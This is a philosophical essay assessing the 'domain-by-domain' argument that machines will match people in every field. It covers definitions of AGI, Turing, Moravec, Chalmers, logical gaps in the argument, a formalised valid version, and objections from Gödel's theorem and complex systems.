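# From narrow AI milestones to artificial general intelligence: the domain-by-domain argument

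## What is the domain-by-domain argument?

The domain-by-domain argument holds that machines will eventually match people in every field, because they have already done so in one field after another and no field is out of reach in principle. Versions of it have circulated since the first digital computers. Its conclusion is only about capability. A machine could match people at everything without being conscious, and whether that would be good for anyone is a separate question.

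### Domains, milestones and general intelligence

A domain is a field of human activity in which one can compare performances, such as chess, translation or surgery. A milestone is the first time a machine reaches a stated level in a domain, usually that of human experts. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, reached a milestone in May 1997 when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Deep Blue is also the standard example of narrow AI, a system that performs well in one domain or a few and is useless outside them. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) write that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car with a chessboard in front of its camera could not make a legal move.

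Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, is roughly a system that can do, or learn to do, most or all of the cognitive work people can do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the term caught on mainly as a reaction to "narrow AI". He said people saw a program that could beat Kasparov at chess but do nothing else, and they wanted one that could do everything.

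Definitions of AGI use different criteria. Some are based on breadth of performance. Google DeepMind, in a 2025 statement quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Others are based on the ability to learn. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, cites a common definition of AGI as a system that could understand or learn any intellectual task that a human being can. François Chollet's definition, also in this group, is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Still others are based on economic output. The usual example is OpenAI's charter, which Patel loosely paraphrases as requiring a system that can do every single job.

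The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Sutskever asked Patel to imagine a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a very fast learner who knows little and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. That system would satisfy a learning definition on its first day but fail the other two until it had trained. A system that did every existing job but could never learn a new one would fail the learning definition and satisfy the other two. The domain-by-domain argument concludes with a claim about performance across domains, so it leads most directly to AGI in the breadth sense, and establishing AGI in either of the other senses requires further argument. Yampolskiy uses a stricter definition, calling an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People fail that test, so a machine could equal people in every human domain and still not be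 an AGI by his definition.

### Two forms of the argument

Two different inferences go by this one argument, and they need different evidence.

The in-principle form of the argument holds that the brain is a physical system, and that a computer with enough memory, enough speed and the right program could do what it does. Since the brain does whatever people do when they play chess or diagnose an illness, a machine that performs as well as people is possible in any human domain. This reasoning doesn't depend on milestones, and it doesn't predict when such machines will arrive. Someone could have accepted it in 1950, when computers could beat people at little besides arithmetic, and a machine's win at Go gives people who reject its premises no reason to change their minds.

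The extrapolating form of the argument is that machines passed people at arithmetic, then at checkers, then at chess, and the remaining domains resemble these in whatever respect mattered, so machines will pass people there too. This form relies entirely on the record of past milestones. A long and varied run of them supports the conclusion better than a single one, and a domain where machines still trailed people after decades of serious effort would count against it. If the milestones also arrive at a measurable pace, this form can be used to predict when machines will pass people in the remaining domains.

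In practice people slide between the in-principle form, which is about what AI could do, and the extrapolating form, which is about what it will do. Even together, the two forms need further premises to support a conclusion about AGI, for instance that one system can combine abilities that separate machines have shown.

### Reasoning from the brain

Turing (1950) supplied the main technical idea behind the in-principle form of the argument. A digital computer can mimic any discrete-state machine, meaning one that moves by jumps between definite states, provided that the computer has enough storage and speed and somebody writes the program. Turing called computers "universal machines" for this reason. In practice, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new task. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a suitably programmed computer could do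 well in the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which.

Turing then took up what he called arguments from various disabilities, in which a critic grants that machines can do everything shown so far but adds that "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X included having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He observed that critics usually offered no support for these claims, and he suspected that the claims rested on unconscious induction. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, finds them ugly, limited to one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that all machines must be like this. But many of those limits came from small storage,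 and until shortly before Turing wrote, a machine that could store even a thousand digits was very rare.

Turing gave this reply to Ada Lovelace's claim, written in 1842, that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed, had no pretensions to originate anything. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had fairly reported the evidence she had, but that it did not settle what machines could do. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so if any discrete-state machine can originate something, the Engine could have done so too, with enough storage and speed and a suitable program.

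Turing's reply about disabilities removes a bad reason for thinking that machines cannot do X, but it does not show that they can. To show that, he needed universality, which helps only if a discrete-state machine can do what the brain does, and a determined critic will deny this. The reply also creates a problem for the other form of the argument, which relies on a list of domains in which machines have beaten people. Turing thought the works and customs of mankind were poor material for induction, and compared people who rely on them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. On his view, three centuries of clumsy machines could not show what machines must lack. The list of domains is also a sample of the works of mankind, so if he was right, fifty years of clever machines may not show what machines will achieve.

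Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion bits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He presented this as a conjecture and did not derive it from a series of earlier successes.

Sutskever, who had worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat professional Go players, gave a shorter version of the in-principle argument at the University of Toronto's convocation on 6 June 2025. According to the news site The Decoder, in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he argued that the brain is a biological computer, so a digital computer should be able to "do the same things". He called this the one-sentence summary of why AI would eventually do all the things people can do, "not just some of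 them, but all of them".

The rhetorical question shifts the burden onto doubters, who must now name something about the biological computer that a digital one cannot reproduce. That is fair in an argument about what is possible, but Sutskever also predicted what future research would achieve. In the extracts that Shimabukuro (2025) published, he conceded that AI could not yet do many things as well as people, but said that it would keep getting better, "slowly but surely", until the day came. The fact that the brain is a computer does not establish that prediction or his timescale of three, five or maybe ten years.

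Sutskever is one of the best-known defenders of the in-principle form, but he does not believe that extending present methods will lead to AGI. In a later interview with Patel, he said that what people are doing now "will go some distance and then peter out", that it would keep improving without becoming the real thing, and that nobody yet knows how to build the real thing. He may be wrong about the methods, but his doubts about them are consistent with the in-principle form.

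### Reasoning from the record

The best-known picture of the extrapolating form comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes a "landscape of human competence", with arithmetic and rote memorisation as its lowlands, theorem proving and chess as its foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction as its high peaks. Computer performance is water slowly rising over this landscape. It had begun to flood the lowlands half a century earlier, when computers replaced human calculators and record clerks. By 1998 it had reached the foothills. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, and in 1996 the program EQP had proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Moravec wrote that, at the present rate, the water would cover the peaks "within another half century", or by about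 2048.

Moravec also used the in-principle form of the argument. He began from Turing's point that computers are universal machines, so no human ability is in principle beyond them. But his date rests on a trend in hardware. The human retina performs about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second. That is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected home computers to reach that figure before 2030, about two decades before his date for computers to match the last human abilities.

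Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured that fraction independently, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, a third would have sounded plausible too. Moravec's explanation of why AI had disappointed people up to then is stronger. From 1960 to 1990, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at around 1 MIPS, because budgets shrank as fast as machines became cheaper. If progress follows computing power, those thirty years were a poor guide to the next thirty, and colleagues who expected human-level machines to take centuries were extrapolating from a period when researchers' computing power had not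 grown.

The height of the land means different things in Moravec's landscape and in a later version of it. Moravec's peaks are the things people do well because their ancestors' survival depended on them, and his lowlands are things people do badly. On that reading, the flood is an empirical claim that machines take over human abilities roughly from weakest to strongest. The physicist Max Tegmark later redrew the landscape for his book *Life 3.0*. In his caption, which the website LifeArchitect.ai reproduces in *AI: The Great Flood*, elevation represents how hard a task is for computers. This makes the order true by definition, since computers will do what is easiest for them first. Forecasters need to know a peak's height before the water reaches it, and the redrawn map gives them no way to measure it.

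In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in passages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Ray Kurzweil wrote that the world was already well into an era of narrow AI, with systems that performed specific functions "at human levels or better". He predicted that narrow AI would "continue to become less narrow" as researchers refined their methods, found new algorithms and combined several methods in one architecture. A thousand separate programs, each covering its own domain, could in principle fulfil Moravec's extrapolation, whereas Kurzweil's claim is that individual systems will become broader, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI. Kurzweil's claim also needs more evidence, because by 2005 the list of matched domains had been growing for decades while the systems on it still mostly did one thing each. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel also quote, expected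 in 2014 that software would outperform people at a growing range of tasks, but he treated a machine that could replace people across the board as a separate, further development with its own problems.

### From a news item to a date

Forecasts of AGI have often used the extrapolating form since Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made theirs in the 1950s. A recent example is the speech that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, started from software, where he said AI systems were already more capable than the vast majority of engineers and Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He told the audience that these capabilities "will not stop at coding" and that the same would happen, and had begun to happen,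 in science and robotics. Clark had evidence that Moravec lacked, because most of Clark's examples, from mathematics to the remote operation of laboratory equipment, drew on the same underlying model, whereas Deep Blue and EQP were unrelated programs.

A month later, a single result prompted many more such arguments. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the forecasting site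 Metaculus had put the event in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035 just before the announcement.

People then differed over how far to generalise from the surprising result. Some applied it to other problems in mathematics. Within a week, prediction markets raised the chance that P versus NP, the central open question about which problems computers can solve quickly, would be resolved before 2028 from 5 per cent to over 50. Mowshowitz called that an overreaction, though he thought the old figure was too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expected the methods to generalise to anything one can definitely test. That doesn't cover every human domain, but he included the improvement of AI itself, which allows a second way of arguing from a milestone to a date. In the extrapolating form of the argument, success in one domain is evidence about the others. If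 the domain is AI research, success there could also cause success in the others. Croxton (2026) uses this causal argument in *'I was seriously wrong'* to get from AI that speeds up research to a headline about superintelligence "as soon as next year".

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) asked in its headline whether the Singularity had come, the point at which AI drives progress too fast for people to follow. It cited ten days of results in mathematics, theoretical physics and the theory of computation, but noted that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) wrote that AI had overtaken people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". If mathematics is the right measure of difficulty, there can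 be little left that AI cannot do. Moravec's map, however, places theorem proving in the foothills, below walking, handling objects and dealing with other people. A forecaster who uses that map will want to know how well machines do those things before putting a year on AGI.

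## Does the conclusion follow from the premises?

People usually state the domain-by-domain argument in a sentence or two, and in that form its conclusion does not follow, even if every premise is true:

1. Machines have already matched people in many domains.
2. No domain is out of reach in principle. For each one, a machine that performs as well as people is possible.
3. Therefore, a machine will one day match people in every domain.

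The first premise is that in some human domains, a machine already performs at least as well as people. The second is that such a machine is possible for every domain. The conclusion is that there is, or will be, a single machine that performs at least as well as people in every domain. This doesn't follow, because the premises don't establish that one machine could cover every domain, or that such a machine will ever exist.

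Reaching the conclusion from the second premise takes three inferences. The first is from a machine for each domain, possibly a different one each time, to a single machine for every domain. The second is from things being possible separately to their being possible together, and the third is from what is possible to what will happen. Calling the resulting machine generally intelligent requires a fourth inference, from its parts to the whole. Any of these inferences can fail even if the others hold.

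### One machine each, or one machine for all

A quantifier shift is the error of inferring "one machine does every task" from "every task is done by some machine". The Fallacy Files' *Quantifier-Shift Fallacy* illustrates the error with causes. Even if every event is caused by some event, it does not follow that a single event caused them all. For machines, three domains are enough for a counterexample.

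| | Chess | Translation | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | yes | no | no |
| Machine B | no | yes | no |
| Machine C | no | no | yes |

Every column of the table contains a "yes" but no row contains three, so each domain has a machine that covers it but no single machine covers them all. The reverse inference is valid, because if one machine covered every domain, every column would contain a "yes".

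A plural noun can hide the shift. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) quotes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 prediction that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Many narrow programs could fulfil this prediction if they meant machines taken together, but if they meant each machine, or even one machine, they were predicting AGI.

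Critics of AI can make the same mistake. Turing considered an objection based on a result in mathematical logic, that any given digital computer will answer some questions wrongly or never answer them. A person who finds such a question may feel superior to the machine. Turing replied that the person has beaten only that machine, and that there is "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Even if for every machine there were a cleverer person, it would not follow that any one person is cleverer than every machine.

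For digital computers, the step from many machines to one gets some support from Turing's point that computers are universal, but not from the form of the argument. If machines A, B and C differ only in their programs, a single computer can do all three jobs. In Turing's description, however, somebody changes the program between jobs. Without that person, the computer has to store all the programs at once and select which one to run.

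### Possible separately and possible together

A shopper with £1,000 can afford any one of ten £200 items, but not all ten. So, in the notation above, we cannot simply move a ◇ from after "for every *d*" to before it. Leibniz relied on a similar point in his account of possible worlds. Messina and Rutherford explain in *Leibniz on Compossibility* that he held some possible things to be "incompossible", meaning that they cannot belong to the same world.

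The Manchester computer that Turing described could hold about 165,000 binary digits, so it could have stored any one of ten 100,000-digit programs, but no two of them together. More storage would solve that problem, but some other conflicts are harder to remove. One robot could be slim enough to crawl through a drainpipe and another strong enough to lift a patient out of bed, but a single body might not be able to do both.

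The human brain shows that one system can have ordinary competence across all human abilities. But milestones usually compare machines with experts, and at that level the human population is a counterexample to the quantifier shift, because every domain has human experts but no one is an expert in all of them. A single machine that matched the experts in every domain would be doing something no brain has done.

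### From the parts to the whole

Suppose one system contains a chess program, a translation program and a surgery program, each as good as a human expert. The whole system may still not be as good as a person who can do all three. Assuming that it is, without further grounds, commits the fallacy of composition, the mistake of inferring that a whole has a property because its parts have it.

Some inferences from parts to wholes are sound. If all the parts of a chair are wooden, the chair is wooden. But a chair whose parts are all cheap may be expensive, as a Rietveld chair is. In *The fallacies of composition and division*, van Eemeren and Grootendorst argue that a property transfers safely only if it is absolute, meaning that one can check for it without comparing the thing with a standard for its kind, and does not depend on how the parts fit together. "Wooden" meets both conditions. "Poisonous"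 is absolute but depends on structure, because sodium and chlorine are both poisonous but together make table salt. "World-class" fails both conditions, so eleven world-class footballers may not make a world-class team.

"Matches people" also fails both conditions. It is a comparison, and the standard changes between the part and the whole. We compare a translation program with a translator, but the whole system with somebody who can move between kinds of work. It also depends on structure. Suppose a surgeon has to change the plan of an operation because of something a patient mentions in Portuguese. A translation program and a surgery program could each match the experts and still fail this patient if nothing passed the correctly translated remark to the surgery program. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, includes this requirement in his definition of AGI,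 which says that one system has to perform the tasks of narrow AI, or most of them, "in a coordinated fashion".

A system with excellent parts may still be a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of an investigative team of excellent researchers, which may well be excellent too, unless its members cannot work with each other. The argument therefore needs information about how the parts work together, which a list of the parts does not contain.

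One way to avoid the problem is to count combined tasks, such as operating on a patient who speaks another language, as separate domains. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) formalizes this with an operation that joins two tasks into a third task in the same family. This makes the list of domains much longer. Ten domains yield 45 pairs, and 1,013 combinations of two or more. The premise that a machine is possible for each domain then has to be true of every combination too, including many on which nobody has tested a machine.

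### From "possible" to "will happen"

An argument needs a claim about people's motives and circumstances to get from what they can do to what they will do. For example, nobody will ever translate the Lima telephone directory into Latin, although it would be possible.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, makes such a claim explicitly. One of his arguments for human-level AI is that the brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it, and that an emulation would be a human-level AI. He concludes that there will be such an AI "absent defeaters". He relies on the principle that people who have the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. Defeaters are whatever stops people from using the capacity, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. Chalmers avoids defining a defeater as anything that would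 prevent the outcome, because that would make his conclusion nearly trivial.

His principle starts from a capacity, which is more than a bare possibility. The difference matters in a dispute between Rapaport and two critics of AGI, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. They argue, most recently in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), that AGI is impossible because nobody can obtain adequate mathematical models of a system as complex as the human brain. Rapaport objected that their earlier book had shown AGI to be impossible only in practice, with current mathematics, and not logically impossible. Even if he is right, the domain-by-domain argument needs more than logical possibility. If a machine surgeon were logically possible but nobody could ever discover how to build one, no amount of motivation would produce it.

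Throughout the argument, "possible" therefore has to mean that people could at some point build the machine. Someone who defends the second premise using the logical sense of "possible" and then relies on the practical sense is equivocating, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia's stock example, the argument that death is happiness because each is "the end of life".

### A version that is valid

Three added premises, on persistence, completeness and combination, close these gaps. The matching premise is the original argument's second premise, renamed. T(*m*) means "*m* uses its abilities together, as the work requires".

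1. *Matching premise.* For each human domain, a machine that performs as well as people is possible: ∀*d* ◇∃*m* M(*m*, *d*).
2. *Persistence premise.* If a machine of some kind is possible, people will in the end build it, because research continues and nothing stops it. They also keep the ability to build what they have built before.
3. So each domain will at some time have its machine: ∀*d* F ∃*m* M(*m*, *d*).
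4. *Completeness premise.* Human abilities divide into a finite list of domains, and a system that covers the list and uses its abilities together can do everything people can do.
5. So at some time every domain will have its machine: F ∀*d* ∃*m* M(*m*, *d*).
6. *Combination premise.* If every domain will have its machine, then a single system that has all these abilities and uses them together is possible: ◇∃*m* [∀*d* M(*m*, *d*) ∧ T(*m*)].
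7. So, by the persistence premise again, people will build such a system: F ∃*m* [∀*d* M(*m*, *d*) ∧ T(*m*)].
8. So, by the completeness premise, there will be a system that can do everything people can do.

This version is valid, so nobody can consistently accept the four premises and reject the conclusion. The move from step 3 to step 5 is safe because the list of domains is finite, although it looks like another quantifier shift, this time from "every domain has a date" to "one date serves for every domain". One of the dates must be the latest, and since people keep the ability to build the earlier machines, they have all of them from then on. If the list were infinite, every domain could eventually get its machine without all of them ever having one on the same day.

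No premise states that the machines are possible together, because the persistence premise already implies it. If people will build and keep every machine that is possible, then all of those machines must be able to exist together. Similarly, a shopper with £1,000 will not buy every item they could afford on its own, because they cannot afford all of them together. Anyone who thinks the machines compete for the same money, chips or researchers should reject the persistence premise as stated.

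Chalmers recommends setting out speculative arguments in this form because it shows what an opponent has to deny. Landgrebe and Smith deny the matching premise, at least for conversation and for open-ended adaptation to new situations. Someone who accepts that premise but doubts the conclusion has to dispute one of the other three premises.

A valid argument can still leave its conclusion in doubt. A reader who gives each of the four premises a 90 per cent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all four only about a 66 per cent chance of being true. The conclusion could be more likely than that, because it might be true for some other reason. For example, a developer might train one system on everything from the start instead of joining separate machines, so AGI could arrive even if the combination premise were false. Refuting a premise would therefore defeat this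 argument for AGI, but it would not show that AGI will not arrive.

### The extrapolating form needs a different premise

The valid version does not rely on past milestones such as Deep Blue and AlphaGo. The extrapolating version does, but past successes do not entail the next one, so the argument is inductive and can at best make its conclusion probable.

In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (2003) calls the basic pattern a weak syllogism: if A is true, then B is true; B is true; therefore, A becomes more plausible. Let A be the claim that machines will match people in every domain, and B the claim that they will match people at Go. A implies B, and AlphaGo showed that B was true, so A became more plausible. By the rules of probability, the new probability of A is P(A | B) = P(A) / P(B), so a less expected milestone raises it more. A forecaster who had given A 30 per cent should move to 60 per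 cent if they had given B 50 per cent, but only to 33 per cent if they had given B 90 per cent.

The inference looks stronger than it is, because a success in one domain raises the chance of success in all of them, even if success in the others is no more likely than before. Suppose that Go and surgery are the only two domains left, and that a forecaster gives machines a 50 per cent chance of matching people at each and treats the two as unrelated. The chance that machines match people at both is 25 per cent. After a machine wins at Go, that chance rises to 50 per cent, but only because Go is now settled, and the chance for surgery is still 50 per cent.

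The forecaster needs the continuity premise to learn something about surgery from Go. This premise is that success in the domains matched so far is evidence of success in the rest. Here it means that success at Go raises the probability of success at surgery, or P(surgery | Go) > P(surgery). Whether this holds depends on how the two domains are related, so it could be true of some pairs of domains and false of others.

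Roitblat argues that it is a fallacy, called affirming the consequent, to infer a system's method from its success on a test, because the system might have used a general method or one that works only for that test. He gives the example of chess, which some people, including Douglas Hofstadter, had argued would take general intelligence to win. The best programs turned out to win by searching a tree of moves and countermoves. Roitblat is right that success does not prove a general method. But it can make a general method more plausible, which is an inference of the same form that Jaynes calls a weak syllogism. How much more plausible depends on how likely a specialised method would have been to succeed as well.

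Past experience also affects how much weight the evidence deserves. Jaynes imagines a policeman who sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery and immediately decides that the man is dishonest. If police officers saw this several times a night and the man always turned out to be innocent, they would soon learn to ignore it. Similarly, if one celebrated milestone after another turned out to depend on a method that worked nowhere else, forecasters would have reason to discount the next one.

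Even with the continuity premise, a record of separate machines supports only the prediction that the remaining domains will get their own machines. The conclusion that a single system will have every human ability still requires the combination and completeness premises. A record of single systems that each covered more domains than the last would be better evidence for that conclusion, provided the trend continued.

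### Three conclusions of increasing strength

The weakest conclusion is that every domain will have a machine that matches human performance in it. This needs only the matching and persistence premises, or the continuity premise in the extrapolating form. That is enough for some economic claims. If a machine translates as well as a translator and costs less, an agency can stop hiring translators even if the machine can do nothing else. A different machine in each trade could push down wages in all of them, but only if the machines are cheap, and the matching premise covers performance, not price. The weakest conclusion does not support the claim that firms could do without people, because somebody might still have to pass work from one machine to another.

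A stronger conclusion is that one system will cover every domain, which corresponds to AGI in the breadth sense. This conclusion also requires the combination premise. If "every domain" means everything people can do, rather than everything on a given list, it requires the completeness premise as well.

The strongest conclusion is that one system will be able to learn domains nobody prepared it for. This does not obviously follow from the four premises. A system could cover every domain on today's list, use all its abilities together, and still be unable to learn a game invented next year. A defender can reply that people learn new games, so learning an unfamiliar domain is itself a human ability and belongs on the list. The conclusion then follows, but only because the matching premise now includes the claim that a machine could learn unfamiliar domains as well as people do, which is most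 of what the defender set out to prove. That claim needs its own evidence, which a chess win by a program that can learn nothing else does not provide.

Majumdar argues that a system with finite resources cannot carry its learning over to an unlimited range of tasks, so the strongest conclusion must also be limited to domains that people could take up. A good enough learner could eventually cover all of these, as Sutskever's imagined 15-year-old might by training for one profession after another.

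## Can a machine match every human ability in principle?

The matching premise holds that people could build a machine to match them in any given domain. Checking one domain at a time can't settle it, because the disputed domains are the ones where no such machine exists yet. Defenders of the premise instead base their argument on the brain, a physical object that already supports human performance in all of these domains.

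### Two arguments from the brain

Chalmers's emulation argument has three premises: the human brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it, and an emulation would be human-level AI. He defines human-level AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and he expects it within centuries if nothing stops people from building it.

The first premise, that the brain is a machine, is an assumption about physics. Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ in the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain.

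The second premise is mostly about computation. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers argues that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that this is enough to emulate any machine. But simulating every molecule in a brain might need a bigger computer than anyone could ever build, so this doesn't show that people will have the capacity. His argument about what is possible therefore also extrapolates from scientific progress, because scientists keep improving their understanding and simulations of biological machines, with no limit in sight.

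The third premise is about behaviour. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that an emulated brain might behave like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by a system's physical outputs and its dispositions to produce them. The domain-by-domain argument can do the same, since it is only about performance. But a brain's outputs are nerve signals, so an emulated surgeon would still need hands, and the corresponding premise for surgery also depends on robotics.

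Chalmers's second argument, the evolutionary argument, is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, people can too. Human designers have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should be able to do it much faster. Chalmers makes the assumption about physics explicit by adding that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously". The argument makes no assumption about computation, so the intelligent machine need not run on a digital computer. Its designers also need not understand how it works, since natural selection produced intelligence without any understanding.

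One objection to this argument is that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat. Chalmers mentions both possibilities but still finds the argument plausible on its face. The objection about luck deserves more weight than he gives it. Anyone who asks how intelligence arose must live on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are, so a single success is weak evidence about the odds. But designers, unlike evolution, have a working brain to study, so they need less luck.

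Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection to both arguments is a strong form of dualism, which holds that human behavior depends partly on nonphysical processes that nobody can emulate or create. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one, though he doesn't consider the question entirely settled. Dualism threatens the matching premise only if the nonphysical part of the mind improves someone's performance at a task, such as translation or surgery, in a way that no machine could equal.

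### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and later the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematics shows that people are not computers. They relied on Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which is about formal systems, or sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Let F be a formal system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G(F), that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F did prove G(F), it could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore prove the negation of G(F), which would make F inconsistent. So F does not prove G(F), which means that G(F) is true.

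A computer program that produces mathematical theorems amounts to a formal system, F. Lucas argues that a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the system's Gödel sentence, G(F), is true, while the program cannot prove it, so the person is not that program. He applies the same reasoning to every other program. Turing had answered a similar objection by saying that nobody triumphs over all machines at once, but Lucas's argument requires only that a person outdo each machine separately.

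*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay on the blog Against Professional Philosophy that defends the argument, lists what it assumes about the person. The person must never endorse a false statement of a certain kind, or must at least be entitled to trust the system in question. These are statements that every whole number has some property one can check number by number, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". The person must also understand enough logic to get from trust in the system to the truth of G(F). Finally, one fixed machine must capture all of the person's mathematical ability.

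The usual reply is that a person can go further than F only by knowing that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can generally prove that conditional itself. A person can reasonably claim to know that a short list of textbook axioms is consistent. But if F is the program that produces everything a person believes about mathematics, it would be far too large for anyone to check, and it may well be inconsistent, since people make mistakes. Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, likewise rejects the premise that people can come to know the Gödel sentence of every consistent system.

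Penrose later tried to avoid the need to check the program. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of his newer version. Suppose F captures all my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that G(F′) is true. But F′ cannot prove G(F′), although it was supposed to contain everything I can know on that assumption. This contradiction shows that F does not capture all my reasoning.

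This version of Penrose's argument depends on people knowing that their own reasoning is sound. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent formal system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If people reason as formal systems do, they should expect to be unable to prove their own soundness. Penrose's opponents therefore have a principled reason to reject his premise.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, most of the matching premise would still hold. Chalmers points out that an artificial system need not be a computer. Penrose thinks the brain is a physical mechanism that uses quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, engineers could try to build devices that use them too. Chalmers gives the same reply to Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain works by following symbolic rules. The Lucas-Penrose argument is also about an idealised person's ability to recognise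 infinitely many truths. A real mathematician proves a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, and nothing in Gödel's work rules out a machine that proves all of them.

### Systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. The core argument is unchanged from the 2022 first edition. In Rapaport's reconstruction, it is that the brain is a complex system, and that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software. This would take a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. On this view, nobody can model complex systems this way, so AGI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

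"Complex" is a technical term here, and Jonathan Simon lists seven properties that Landgrebe and Smith attribute to complex systems. For instance, such a system gains and loses parts over time, and it takes in outside energy that keeps it from settling down. It is also chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow large. If an error in a simulation doubled every second, it would be about a billion billion times as large after one minute. Measuring the starting state twice as accurately would keep the simulation on track for only one more second.

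Rapaport distinguishes the weaker claim that no *known* mathematics can model complex systems from the stronger claim that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith make the stronger claim and give the halting problem as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean. The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose that a program H could always do this. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H predicts that it will stop and stopping otherwise. H would be wrong about this program, so no such H can ever exist.

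Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof about complex systems. They survey existing methods and find them inadequate, then add that better methods would require discoveries more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have ruled out such discoveries. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and points out that people could have said the same about physics before Newton and Leibniz.

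If machines could never close the gap with humans in mathematics, the premise that they can match every human ability would be false, even if closing it were logically possible. But a survey of present methods is weak evidence that the gap is permanent.

A more damaging objection is that designers may not need a predictive model of the brain. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers are not that reliable, he argues, and a car that has fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They say that science cannot model such a system to any useful degree, not even a parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error. Rapaport replies that people build steam engines and computers, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves list among the systems that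 mathematics cannot fully analyse.

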